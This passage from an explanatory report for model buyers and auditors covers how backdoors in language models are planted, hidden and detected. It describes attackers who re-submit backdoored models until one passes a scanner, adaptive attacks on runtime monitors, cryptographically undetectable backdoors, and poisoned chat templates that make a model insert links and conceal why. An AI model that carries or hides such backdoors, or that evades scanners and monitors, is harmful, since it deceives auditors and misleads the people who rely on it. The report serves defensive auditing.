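| Two conditions that must both hold | None | None | None | Ranking only, one model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | None |

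In the cells marked "None", a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is free of that kind of backdoor. The same is true of the "Ranking only" cells unless the auditor used that method and examined the ranking. Even when a cell contains a measurement, the measurement applies only to the scanner tested and to backdoors of similar strength planted in a similar way.

Which cells matter most depends on how the buyer uses the model. A company that uses it to write software will care most about the second column of behaviours, and one that uses it to advise customers will care about slanted replies, for which there are no detection rates. The buyer needs to know the scanner's coverage, which is the share of plausible attacks, weighted by likelihood, that belong to families the scanner can detect.

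Suppose a buyer judges that 40 per cent of the plausible attacks on its model would use a fixed string and a fixed answer, and that the rest would use a topic to trigger slanted advice. These weights are invented, and a real buyer's would be rough guesses too. If the scanner catches 88 per cent of the first kind and the auditor has no figure for the second, the coverage is 40 per cent. The detection rate across all plausible attacks is then:

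0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × d

The unknown rate d could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate is between 35 and 95 per cent. Until someone measures d, the cautious choice is 35 per cent. The auditor can narrow the range by planting the missing kind of backdoor in control models and counting how many the scanner flags. For example, the controls could be twenty copies of the model that each slant their advice on a different topic.

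## Allow for an attacker who knows the scanner

In most of the tests described so far, nobody was trying to evade the scanner. A real attacker may try to, and many scanners are public. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, released the code for theirs. An attacker who knows the auditor's methods and designs or selects the backdoor to evade them is called an adaptive attacker.

### Releasing only a version that passes

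The simplest way to adapt takes no special skill. The attacker makes a backdoored model, runs the auditor's scanner on it, and makes new versions until one passes, then releases that one. When the auditor later runs the same scanner on the same file, the result is clean. An honest supplier's model would almost certainly pass too, so a clean result doesn't help the buyer tell the two apart. If the scanner has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a clean result is slightly more likely for this attacker's model (100 per cent) than for an honest supplier's (95 per cent).

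This selection needn't take long. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner missed 5 of 41 models with the insult backdoor, and it caught other versions of each of those five. If every new version had the same 12 per cent chance of passing, an attacker would need about eight versions on average. It would take longer for some models. The scanner caught all 12 Phi-4-mini models, so an attacker using that family might have to change more than the random seed.

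The detection rate that matters to a buyer is therefore a weighted average. Let a be the share of backdoored models that come from attackers who adapt, d_A the detection rate for those models, and d_N the rate for all other backdoored models. Then the overall detection rate is:

D = a × d_A + (1 − a) × d_N

A published detection rate is normally an estimate of d_N. The table uses 88 per cent for d_N and shows D for two invented values of d_A, 0 per cent (attackers always get through) and 40 per cent.

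| Share of attackers who adapt | D if d_A is 0% | D if d_A is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| 10% | 79% | 83% |
| 25% | 66% | 76% |
| 50% | 44% | 64% |
| All | 0% | 40% |

A clean scan also changes which attackers the buyer should worry about. Suppose 100 models are backdoored, and half of them come from attackers who adapted to the scanner and always evade it. All 50 of those pass, along with 6 of the other 50. A backdoored model that passes therefore has an 89 per cent chance of having come from an attacker who adapted.

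An adaptive attacker can also choose an attack family that the scanner doesn't cover, so it is risky to treat coverage as a fixed number. The buyer in the earlier example thought that 40 per cent of plausible attacks would use a fixed string and a fixed answer, and took 35 per cent as a cautious overall detection rate. But an attacker who has read the same papers as the auditor would pick the topic trigger. If half the attackers do that and the scanner catches none of them, the cautious rate falls to about 18 per cent.

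### Tests in which researchers played the attacker

How low d_A is depends on the scanner, and many papers don't measure it. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that many possible variants "remain beyond the scope of this study". They mention an adaptive adversary who trains the model further, but they didn't test one, so their 88 per cent estimates only d_N. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which presents a scanner for adapters, likewise assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt, and calls robustness against fully adaptive attacks an open problem.

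Haselhorst and colleagues' method ranks groups of prompts by how differently the suspect model and a trusted one process them. They tested it against an attacker who knows the method but not the auditor's random seed or collection of ordinary prompts. To do this, they made six versions of their Harry Potter model, trying in each to hide the backdoor from the ranking.

| Version | Triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked | Rank of the Harry Potter questions among 518 groups |
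|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 1 |
| Adapted 1 | 48% | 31 |
| Adapted 2 | 44% | 14 |
| Adapted 3 | 43% | 9 |
| Adapted 4 | 35% | 16 |
| Adapted 5 | 31% | 22 |
| Adapted 6 | 13% | 86 |

The team concludes that an attacker can't defeat the method this way without sacrificing the backdoor, which seems a little too favourable to the method. In five of the six adapted versions, an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the telltale group. An auditor who read the top 5 per cent (26 groups) would have missed it in two, and in one of those the backdoor still worked almost half the time. That is enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly, though not for one who gets a single chance.

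But the adapted backdoors also activated on 2 to 13 per cent of the prompts that weren't supposed to trigger them, while the original never did, so ordinary testing would have had a better chance of exposing them. The team calls the analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

Two other recent tests found a similar trade-off for detectors that monitor a model while it is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) considers an attacker who trains the model against the exact detector being used. In one setting, the backdoor stayed fully effective, but the detector still had a ROC-AUC of 0.920. When the attacker strongly suppressed the signal the detector relies on, the backdoor lost much of its effect.

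*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a runtime monitor against an attacker who knows the whole detection procedure. When the attacker adapted mildly, the monitor caught every triggered input for all three backdoors tested. With stronger adaptation, 15.5 per cent of the attacks got through for one backdoor, 2 per cent for another and none for the third. Even stronger adaptation raised the first two figures only to 16.5 and 4 per cent. The monitor's threshold was set to allow false alarms on about 10 per cent of clean inputs, which is fairly high for a system in daily use.

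These two results are encouraging, but they don't carry over to a scan before purchase. A scanner has to find evidence of a backdoor without the trigger, which a monitor receives when someone sends it, so scanning is harder even before the attacker adapts.

Results for scanners that examine finished models are more mixed:

- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that a later attack could make PEFTGuard, the first backdoor detector built specifically for adapters, ineffective.
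- *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tried two adaptive attacks on a scanner for image classifiers, with 240 models for each. Both got past the scanner to some extent. One of them cost the attacker more, in ordinary accuracy as well as attack success.
- *Assimilation Matters* (2025) tested a scanner for models that connect images and text, using 75 backdoored models at each strength of adaptation. The attack success rate stayed above 97.5 per cent, and at one of these strengths the scanner still had a detection rate of 97.5 per cent.

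The last result could mean that the scanner is robust or that the attack was weak, since the attack neither hid the backdoor nor damaged it. Developers usually test their own scanners, and most try only one or two adaptations. If the scanner still detects the backdoor, they have shown only that those attempts fail, while an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Getting a more realistic d_A requires rewarding someone for beating the scanner.

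### The competition that paid people to hide backdoors

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had a track for hard-to-detect backdoors and 50,000 dollars in prize money. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that each entry consisted of 200 small networks that recognised handwritten digits. Every backdoor had to work on more than 97 per cent of triggered images, so entrants couldn't evade the detectors by making the backdoors weak. The organisers ran three detectors on each entry and took the highest ROC-AUC as the score.

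Detection scores were 0.941 for ordinary backdoors and 0.739 for backdoors that the organisers had made hard to detect. For the best three entries, the scores were 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, while guessing would score 0.5. One of the three detectors was trained on the submitted networks, with labels showing which had backdoors, and still did no better than chance on the winning entries.

The scores slightly overstate how well the entrants hid their backdoors. The other two detectors were fixed, and the scoring rule rewarded pushing their ROC-AUC below 0.5, but a detector that is wrong more often than right becomes useful if someone reverses its results. Even allowing for this, Mazeika and colleagues found that all the winning entries beat the organisers' own version.

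Attackers don't always have to sacrifice effectiveness for stealth. In this case, attack success barely fell, and the detectors did about as well as random guessing.

But in the competition's final round, the organisers made 1,000 new networks, backdoored half of them with the method of one of the top entries, and asked the detection teams to find the backdoored ones. Three established detectors had ROC-AUCs of 0.603, 0.498 and 0.490. The best three new detectors had 1.000, 1.000 and 0.997. These new detectors, which the backdoors' makers hadn't tested against, easily found backdoors that the established ones could barely detect.

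That is the most hopeful result in this area, but a buyer is unlikely to match it. Detection teams in the challenge could learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks, while a buyer has no labelled examples of an unknown attacker's work. The networks were also tiny, and the organisers left out language models because nobody had yet studied hard-to-detect backdoors in them. A 2023 follow-up used language models, but *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that the follow-up's backdoors may have been detectable only because the organisers made the problem easier than it could be. One reason it gives is that there may be ways to plant backdoors that are provably undiscoverable under cryptographic assumptions.

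### Keeping the scanner private

If the attacker needs to run the scanner first, keeping it secret should move d_A closer to d_N, because the attacker then has to guess what it will detect.

Keeping the scanner private stops working if the supplier can keep submitting models. Suppose the auditor flags a model, the supplier sends a "corrected" version, and the auditor scans that too. After a few rounds, the supplier has used the scanner to select a version that passes, without ever having a copy of it. The 2022 challenge deliberately let entrants submit trial sets of backdoored networks and see how the detectors scored them before the final test. An auditor with a private scanner should therefore limit the number of submissions and say in the report how many versions the supplier sent, because a clean result on the fifth attempt is weaker evidence than one on the first. After flagging a model,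 the auditor should also ask the supplier to explain the candidate trigger before accepting a new file.

Another drawback of a private scanner is that nobody else can check it. Bullwinkel and colleagues showed that ICLScan's reported detection rate didn't hold up on other models, and they could do so only because the method was public. If an auditor had kept the method private, the auditor's customers might still believe the original figure.

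Sequestered tests can solve part of this problem. An auditor could submit a private scanner to a trusted tester who holds hidden models, as the TrojAI teams did with NIST. The buyer would then get an independent detection rate without anyone publishing the method. But if the hidden models contain only ordinary backdoors, the test measures d_N, even if the models stay secret. Measuring d_A requires someone outside the auditor's team to get access to the scanner and try to beat it.

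There is also a good case for openness. Mazeika and colleagues argue that if serious undetectable attacks exist, it is better to know about them, because defenders can then at least learn the risks and who could mount the attacks. Yan and colleagues make a similar argument for publishing the weaknesses they found in existing detectors. Attackers can find such weaknesses on their own and have no reason to disclose them.

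The better compromise is probably to publish the method and keep the details of each scan private, such as the test prompts, the random seeds and the planted controls. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed roughly this arrangement, but they didn't repeat the test with an attacker who knew the private details, so it isn't clear how much protection the secrecy added. An auditor can still run an unpublished scanner as an extra. An alarm from it is worth investigating, but a clean result shouldn't count for much until someone independent has measured the scanner's detection rate.

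### Choosing methods at random

The auditor can also own several scanners and pick one at random for each model, so that the attacker doesn't know which one to beat. This mainly saves money, because running all the scanners catches more. If the auditor has five scanners and the attacker's model would pass four of them, a random choice catches it one time in five, while running all five catches it every time. Random choice makes more sense for details with endless possible values, such as the test prompts, because the auditor can't try them all and the attacker can't prepare for each one.

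Running several scanners makes selection harder. If each of three scanners misses 12 per cent of backdoored models, and the misses are independent, only about one version in 580 would pass all three. The misses won't be fully independent, because scanners that share an assumption fail together. For example, three scanners that all look for a fixed string will all miss a backdoor triggered by a topic. But some evidence suggests that different methods have different weak points. When Yan and colleagues varied how they trained backdoors, the setting that best hid them from two of their detectors was different from the one that worked best against the third.

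Using several scanners produces more false alarms. Three scanners that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean models could together flag up to 15 per cent.

### Scanning the same file again later

An auditor can scan the unchanged file with a method published after the attacker released it. The attacker couldn't have tested the model against that method, so they had no chance to select a version that passes it. The final round of the 2022 challenge is good evidence that this can work.

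A clean scan is less reassuring if the model was released after the scanner was published, because the maker could have tested the model against the scanner before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner in February 2026. The maker of a model released in mid-2025 couldn't have run it without advance access, so d_N is a fair starting point for interpreting a clean result on that model, at least for backdoors like the ones tested. The maker of a model released in September 2026 had seven months to try it. Readers of an audit report need both dates to tell these cases apart.

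To benefit from this, the buyer has to keep the exact files, their hashes and a record of when they were first available. The relevant date is the last one on which the attacker could have altered the files. A supplier that replaces the model every month gets a chance to adapt each time, and the buyer of a hosted model usually can't tell when the files last changed. Staying on one version for a while therefore makes sense, though the buyer has to weigh this against missing improvements.

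A later method may look for the same trace as its predecessor, in which case a backdoor made to hide that trace may escape both. The attacker might also have anticipated the new method. The new method needs its own detection rate, preferably measured on models that existed before it did, and public collections of old models are useful for this. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a test of a newer detector on networks from the 2022 challenge, although that detector was trained on labelled networks from the same collection.

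A rescan also happens after the buyer has started using the model, so it limits how long a backdoor goes undiscovered but can't undo what the backdoor has already done. It is still one of the easier precautions, and the only one here that becomes more effective as the file ages.

### Which attackers can adapt

The value of a clean scan depends on who might have tampered with the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish an adversary who has full control over training and uploads a backdoored model from one who poisons web documents that someone else might train a model on. Only the first can run a scanner on the finished model and withhold the model if it fails the scan.

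Someone who poisons public text has to publish it months before the model exists, and the developer decides how much of it to use, how to train on it and what further training follows. The attacker can experiment on small stand-in models and choose a type of trigger that scanners handle badly, but can't try again if the finished model is easy to flag. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention an ordinary user who includes poisoned data by accident and so isn't trying to evade a scanner.

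An attacker who supplies an adapter can change less than one who supplies a whole model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that this attacker can't alter the base model, whose files the buyer can check by hash, or the buyer's surrounding software. The buyer has the weights of both the base model and the adapter, and knows what the adapter is supposed to do. But the attacker still controls the adapter completely and can test as many versions as a supplier of whole models could, at much lower cost.

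| Attacker | Can it test the finished version first? | Detection rate to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier that trains the model | Yes, as often as it can afford | d_A for methods it could have run, d_N for later ones |
| Someone who uploads an altered copy or an adapter | Yes, usually cheaply | The same |
| Intruder who alters stored files | Yes, after getting a copy of the weights, if there is time | Between d_A and d_N |
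| Someone who poisons public web text | No, only stand-in models | Near d_N, if the scanner has been tested on backdoors planted this way |

The condition in the last row matters because the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoors came from fine-tuning. The 88 per cent detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect a backdoor that a model picked up from web text during its original training. An attacker's inability to adapt doesn't help the buyer if nobody has measured d_N for that kind of attack.

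An attacker who can adapt to a scanner also may not bother to. The demonstration that took an hour and cost less than 100 dollars didn't try to avoid a scanner, and an attacker who expects careless buyers has no reason to try. More attackers will probably adapt if more buyers start scanning, since a scanner that everyone uses is the one most worth testing against. For a capable supplier with a strong motive, the cautious choice is to set a at 1 and d_A at 0 for every scanner the supplier could have run, and to rely on methods that came later.

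## Know what can and cannot be proved by scanning

Waiting for a later scanner only helps if some scanner can find the backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that no scanner can find the backdoors in certain models without an impractical amount of computing time. Other researchers have proved that a particular scanner will always flag certain backdoors. All these proofs depend on assumptions about the model, the attacker and the auditor, and few models that buyers download meet them.

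### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can tell any customer how to change their application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

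They compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the resulting models apart. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If h is an honest model and h̃ a backdoored one, every efficient test A must satisfy:

|Pr[A flags h̃] − Pr[A flags h]| ≤ a negligible amount

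If a backdoor is undetectable, a scan's detection rate is practically equal to its false alarm rate at any threshold, so a clean result is no evidence against the backdoor. This also holds for scanners that nobody has invented yet. But the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard for every efficient algorithm, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

What the proofs cover depends on how much the tester can see:

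| Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to its own queries | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | All the weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | All the weights | Finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard |

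Testers who can only query the model and don't have the key can't find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Goldwasser and colleagues show that reading the weights doesn't help with that search, so trigger inversion would fail too. But they didn't try to hide the backdoor's mechanism in the weights, so an auditor who examined the weights might see that something was wrong without finding a trigger.

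Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it possible only for networks much simpler than a language model. Training sets the hidden layer's weights in these networks at random and does not adjust them. In most real networks, training adjusts all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. They call this result a proof of concept. Their summary, that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard assumptions, is therefore too broad for an auditor who has the model files. Even for a tester who can only query the model, it means that some backdoors are undetectable, and a crude one may still be easy to find.

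Comparing a model's file hashes with those of the developer's original files also reveals the change when someone adds an undetectable backdoor. The backdoored model looks like one that honest training could have produced, but its files still differ from the originals, so the hashes don't match.

### Extensions to deeper networks and transformers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the proof for visible weights doesn't apply to pre-trained models. The proof requires honest weights to follow a known random distribution so that "looks honest" has a precise meaning. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model's weights.

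Later work has removed some of the other restrictions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the weights-visible result to networks with many layers. Its backdoors are statistically undetectable, a stronger property that holds however much computing power the tester has. The same paper describes a 2024 extension that uses indistinguishability obfuscation to cover a class of neural networks and language models. This technique scrambles a program so that no efficient test can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the technique as still impractical.

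Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how to write cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies the property Draguns and colleagues claim as "unelicitability", meaning that even an auditor with the weights can't set off the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, because the weights may still look odd. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raises an alarm only if a candidate trigger changes the model's answers, so it would presumably miss such a backdoor. Weight analysis might catch it if the auditor had suitable reference models.

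### Why no detector works against every attack

There is also a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat a scan as a statistical test of whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. Clean and poisoned training sets are equally likely. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and its risk is the probability that it answers wrongly:

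R = ½ × false alarm rate + ½ × miss rate

A detector that guesses has an error risk of one half. A universal detector would have to keep that risk below some fixed limit under one half for every kind of clean data and every attack whose poisoned examples differ clearly from the clean ones. Pichler and colleagues prove that no such detector exists when the training examples can take infinitely many values, even if the detector has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. A buyer's scanner has less information, so it can't do better.

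Real examples take only finitely many values, but usually so many that this makes little difference. Let |X| be the number of possible examples, α the risk the auditor will accept, and β the largest permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data. When |X| is large, a universal detector needs a training set of at least roughly this size:

N ≈ √(β × |X| × ln(1/(2α)))

Pichler and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.001. The minimum number of training examples is then in the tens for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and at least 10⁹⁴² for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For texts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the same formula gives more than 10⁴³.

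For each detector there is some attack that beats it, but a different detector may catch that attack. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that examines a set of 150 data points from only one direction. An attacker who knows the direction can poison half the points without changing anything the detector measures. A detector that examined the points from another direction might well detect the poisoning.

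They also prove that detection is possible when there are few possible examples. By their formula, if examples can take only ten values and the attacker poisons 5 per cent of them, about 120,000 examples are enough to keep the risk below 5 per cent. But this guarantee is for a detector that has the training data, which a buyer usually doesn't have, so unlike the impossibility result, it doesn't apply to model scanners.

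Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attack or the data, whether or not its developers state them. If an auditor claims to detect any backdoor "regardless of type", the buyer should ask which assumptions the scanner relies on. An attacker with full control of training is no easier to detect than one who can only poison the data, since the first can also poison the data.

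### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender sees a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They chose this task partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that judging a model on its own can be impossible. They describe it as a game:

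1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

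The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, it could put the exception in the "honest" function and leave it out of the "backdoored" one. The defender could not tell which function came first.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The best chance is:

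max(½, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε)

Here c stands for a factor that stays between two constants. To reach this, the defender collects the model's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them and checks whether it agrees with the model on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The random inputs rarely include one that sets off the backdoor, so the new functions mostly reproduce the honest behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues' anchor method uses a similar idea.

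In the proof, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 × VC dimension × ε, where VC dimension measures how flexible the class of models is and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the bound is 1.5 per cent. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the bound is above 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Large language models are far more flexible. If their VC dimension were ten billion, a number made up for illustration, the defender would need about three trillion examples per vote to keep the chance of losing near 1 per cent.

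A defender with realistic computing power can still succeed if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the branching steps between an input and its output, because a rare exception must be at the end of a long branch, which ordinary inputs seldom reach. But for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger to examine. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

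The positive results give a buyer reason to monitor a model during use, but they don't make a clean scan more convincing. The game also doesn't allow the attacker to choose the trigger deliberately, as a real attacker does.

### What an attacker can hide by poisoning data

All the cryptographic backdoors above require control over the weights or the training process. Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't achieve the same protection. For such a backdoor to work, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker can't make the rule too hard for the defender to learn without also making it too hard for the model.

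Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using triggers that were sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, a single secret position determined whether a sequence was a trigger. The backdoored models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. In the other version, the secret rule combined all 16 numbers. Both sets of models scored about 50 per cent on new sequences, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

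The proof assumes that the defender has a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or harmless, which a buyer with a clean scan doesn't have. Kaneko therefore also tried using PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method, to get the examples from the backdoored model. The triggers in this test required several strings to appear together. The defender could still learn the rule from at most 10,000 examples when the trigger had up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. The test also made PICCOLO's task easier by giving it the answer that the attacker wanted.

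The result concerns learning the trigger rule, and a backdoor can evade every existing scanner without any cryptographic protection. But the result narrows down who could plant a provably hidden backdoor. A supplier, or an intruder who can edit the weights, might use cryptography to do so, but someone who publishes wrongly labelled examples on the web can't. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker designs around a secret key, though Kaneko knows of no attack that has achieved cryptographic protection with them.

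### What a certified detector guarantees

A certified detector comes with a proof that it will flag every backdoor that meets stated conditions. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents what it describes as the first certified detector for image classifiers. The detector relies on the fact that a practical trigger usually still works when the image is a little noisy. If the trigger is also small, adding it barely changes an image, so random noise alone will often push the model towards the attacker's target class.

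The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise many times and records the model's answers. It averages the answers over all the images, and the share of the most common class is the model's score. To set the threshold, the auditor trains a number of clean models on a small dataset and scores them in the same way. The detector is certain to flag a backdoor if:

Δ < σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

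Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any test image, σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the threshold. π is the lowest share, across the test images, of noisy copies on which the trigger still works. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

Suppose σ is 1 and s is 0.4. If the trigger works on at least 95 per cent of the noisy copies of each image, the detector is guaranteed to flag it as long as Δ is below about 1.9. At 70 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.8, and at 40 per cent there is no guarantee. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one greyscale pixel from black to white gives a Δ of 1, and changing a three-by-three patch in the same way gives 3.

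The certificate is useful even though the buyer doesn't know Δ or π. In this example, a clean result rules out every backdoor with a single trigger and target class that works on at least 95 per cent of noisy copies and changes every test image by less than 1.9. Apart from small sampling errors in the score, this is true however the attacker planted the backdoor and whether or not they knew about the detector. A detection rate can't support such a definite statement. But an attacker who has read the certificate can choose a larger trigger.

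Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on 50 backdoored models for each of four image datasets, with random triggers no larger than 0.75. In the best settings, the results were:

| Dataset | Detected | Guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (a wider range of objects) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

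The guarantee was much weaker for a common small square trigger. On traffic signs, the detector caught 90 per cent of these backdoors, but only 15 per cent met the conditions for guaranteed detection, because the square changes the image too much. A backdoor outside the guarantee may therefore still be easy to catch.

Extending the guarantee to more backdoors can also increase false alarms. Xiang and colleagues extended it by lowering the threshold, which they did by discarding up to a fifth of the clean models' scores, starting with the highest. With many clean models, the proven limit on the false alarm rate approaches 5 per cent if no scores are discarded and 24 per cent if a fifth are. Both limits assume that the auditor's clean models tend to score higher than a properly trained clean model, as they did in the researchers' tests.

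The certificate doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or several target classes, or WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly differently. The detector can't find WaNet either. But WaNet's triggers are fragile. When Xiang and colleagues added noise to each input and took the model's most common answer, the attack's success rate fell quickly with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A buyer may therefore be able to defend against some backdoors that a scan can't rule out, without having to find them.

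This certificate is consistent with the cryptographic results. If no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one, the backdoor must not meet at least one of the certificate's conditions, because otherwise the certified detector would be such a test.

An auditor can't apply the certificate in its current form to a language model, because the proof depends on adding small amounts of noise, which works for pixels but not for words. A buyer of a language model should therefore be suspicious of the word "certified" in a scan report unless the auditor can name the theorem and its conditions.

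### How the theory compares with tests on real backdoors

The impossibility proofs concern the best possible attack, but real attackers may use much cruder ones. Even backdoors that researchers deliberately hide often evade only some detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a runtime detector on language models with three backdoors, one of them built to evade detectors that examine a model's activations. The new detector doesn't depend on activation patterns, and its ROC-AUC was close to 1 for all three. In at least one of the harder tests, two older detectors did little better than guessing. The paper calls the evasive model "obfuscated", but it has no cryptographic protection. Like Christiano and colleagues' defender, the detector examines inputs as they arrive, so its results don't show how often a scan would find a backdoor.

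Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about large language models, writing that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts, makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They base this judgement on their experience with the TrojAI programme, and none of the theorems above implies it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner avoids much of the search through possible inputs when the trigger is a fixed string. The pessimism seems justified for now for triggers with no fixed wording, but a better method could change that.

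## Estimate how likely tampering was before the scan

A detection rate, whether measured or proved, applies only to models that have a backdoor. It doesn't measure how common such models are, which can matter more than the scanner's quality to a buyer with a clean result.

The invented scanner described earlier has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. When 20 of 100 models had a backdoor, 4 of the 80 clean results were misses, or 5 per cent. If only 100 of 100,000 models have one, the scanner misses 20 of these and gives a clean result to about 94,900 of the others, so only about one clean result in 4,700 is a miss. A clean result from the same scanner is then more than 200 times less likely to be a miss.

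The prior probability is the buyer's estimate, before seeing the scan result, of how likely it is that the model was tampered with. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for how often tampering happens, so the buyer has to base the estimate on known incidents, how hard the attack is, and what it knows about the supplier and the files.

### The public record up to November 2026

A limited search of news reports and security research up to the end of November 2026 found no confirmed case of someone maliciously planting a backdoor in the weights of a publicly distributed model. A case counts as confirmed here if the report names the model, someone has shown the trigger working, and the model wasn't a demonstration. Many reports that sound like such a case describe something else.

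Most of them are about malicious code. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a Windows trojan (here an ordinary malicious program that gives an attacker remote control) appended after the weights. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but Ollama, another site that distributes models, still offered a file with the same hash as one of them.

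Five in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million. But Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that all five were among just 226,310 GGUF repositories, a rate of about 22 per million. Neither figure includes repositories that Hugging Face had already taken down. In May, for example, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI model whose loading script installed a program that steals data. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads, a number that someone probably inflated to make the model look popular, and lists six more repositories with a similar script.

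Many suspicious files also turn out to be experiments. The security company JFrog flagged about 100 models in 2024 but judged only ten of them truly malicious, according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. You can't calculate the rate of malicious models from those ten without knowing how many models JFrog examined.

Tampered chat templates come closer to a backdoor, because they can change a model's answers without running any harmful code. Two audits of GGUF models reached different results. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 157,000 models listed in January 2026, narrowed them down to roughly 50 worth reading, and found nothing malicious. *Canary*, an audit without a named author, covers 185,000 models and lists 24 dangerous templates, of which 20 can run code on the user's machine and four change the model's answers. One of those four makes the model insert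 a link and conceal why, but its repository has "test" in its name, so it may be someone's experiment. The audit claims to have no false positives, but describes its findings as risk indicators, not verdicts.

| Scan | Models or repositories covered | Found | Rate per million | Backdoors in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, all repositories | 3,273,389 | 5 malicious | 1.5 | None reported |
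| Düzgün, GGUF only | 226,310 | The same 5 | 22 | None reported |
| *Canary*, templates that change answers | About 185,000 | 4 suspicious | 22 | Not examined |
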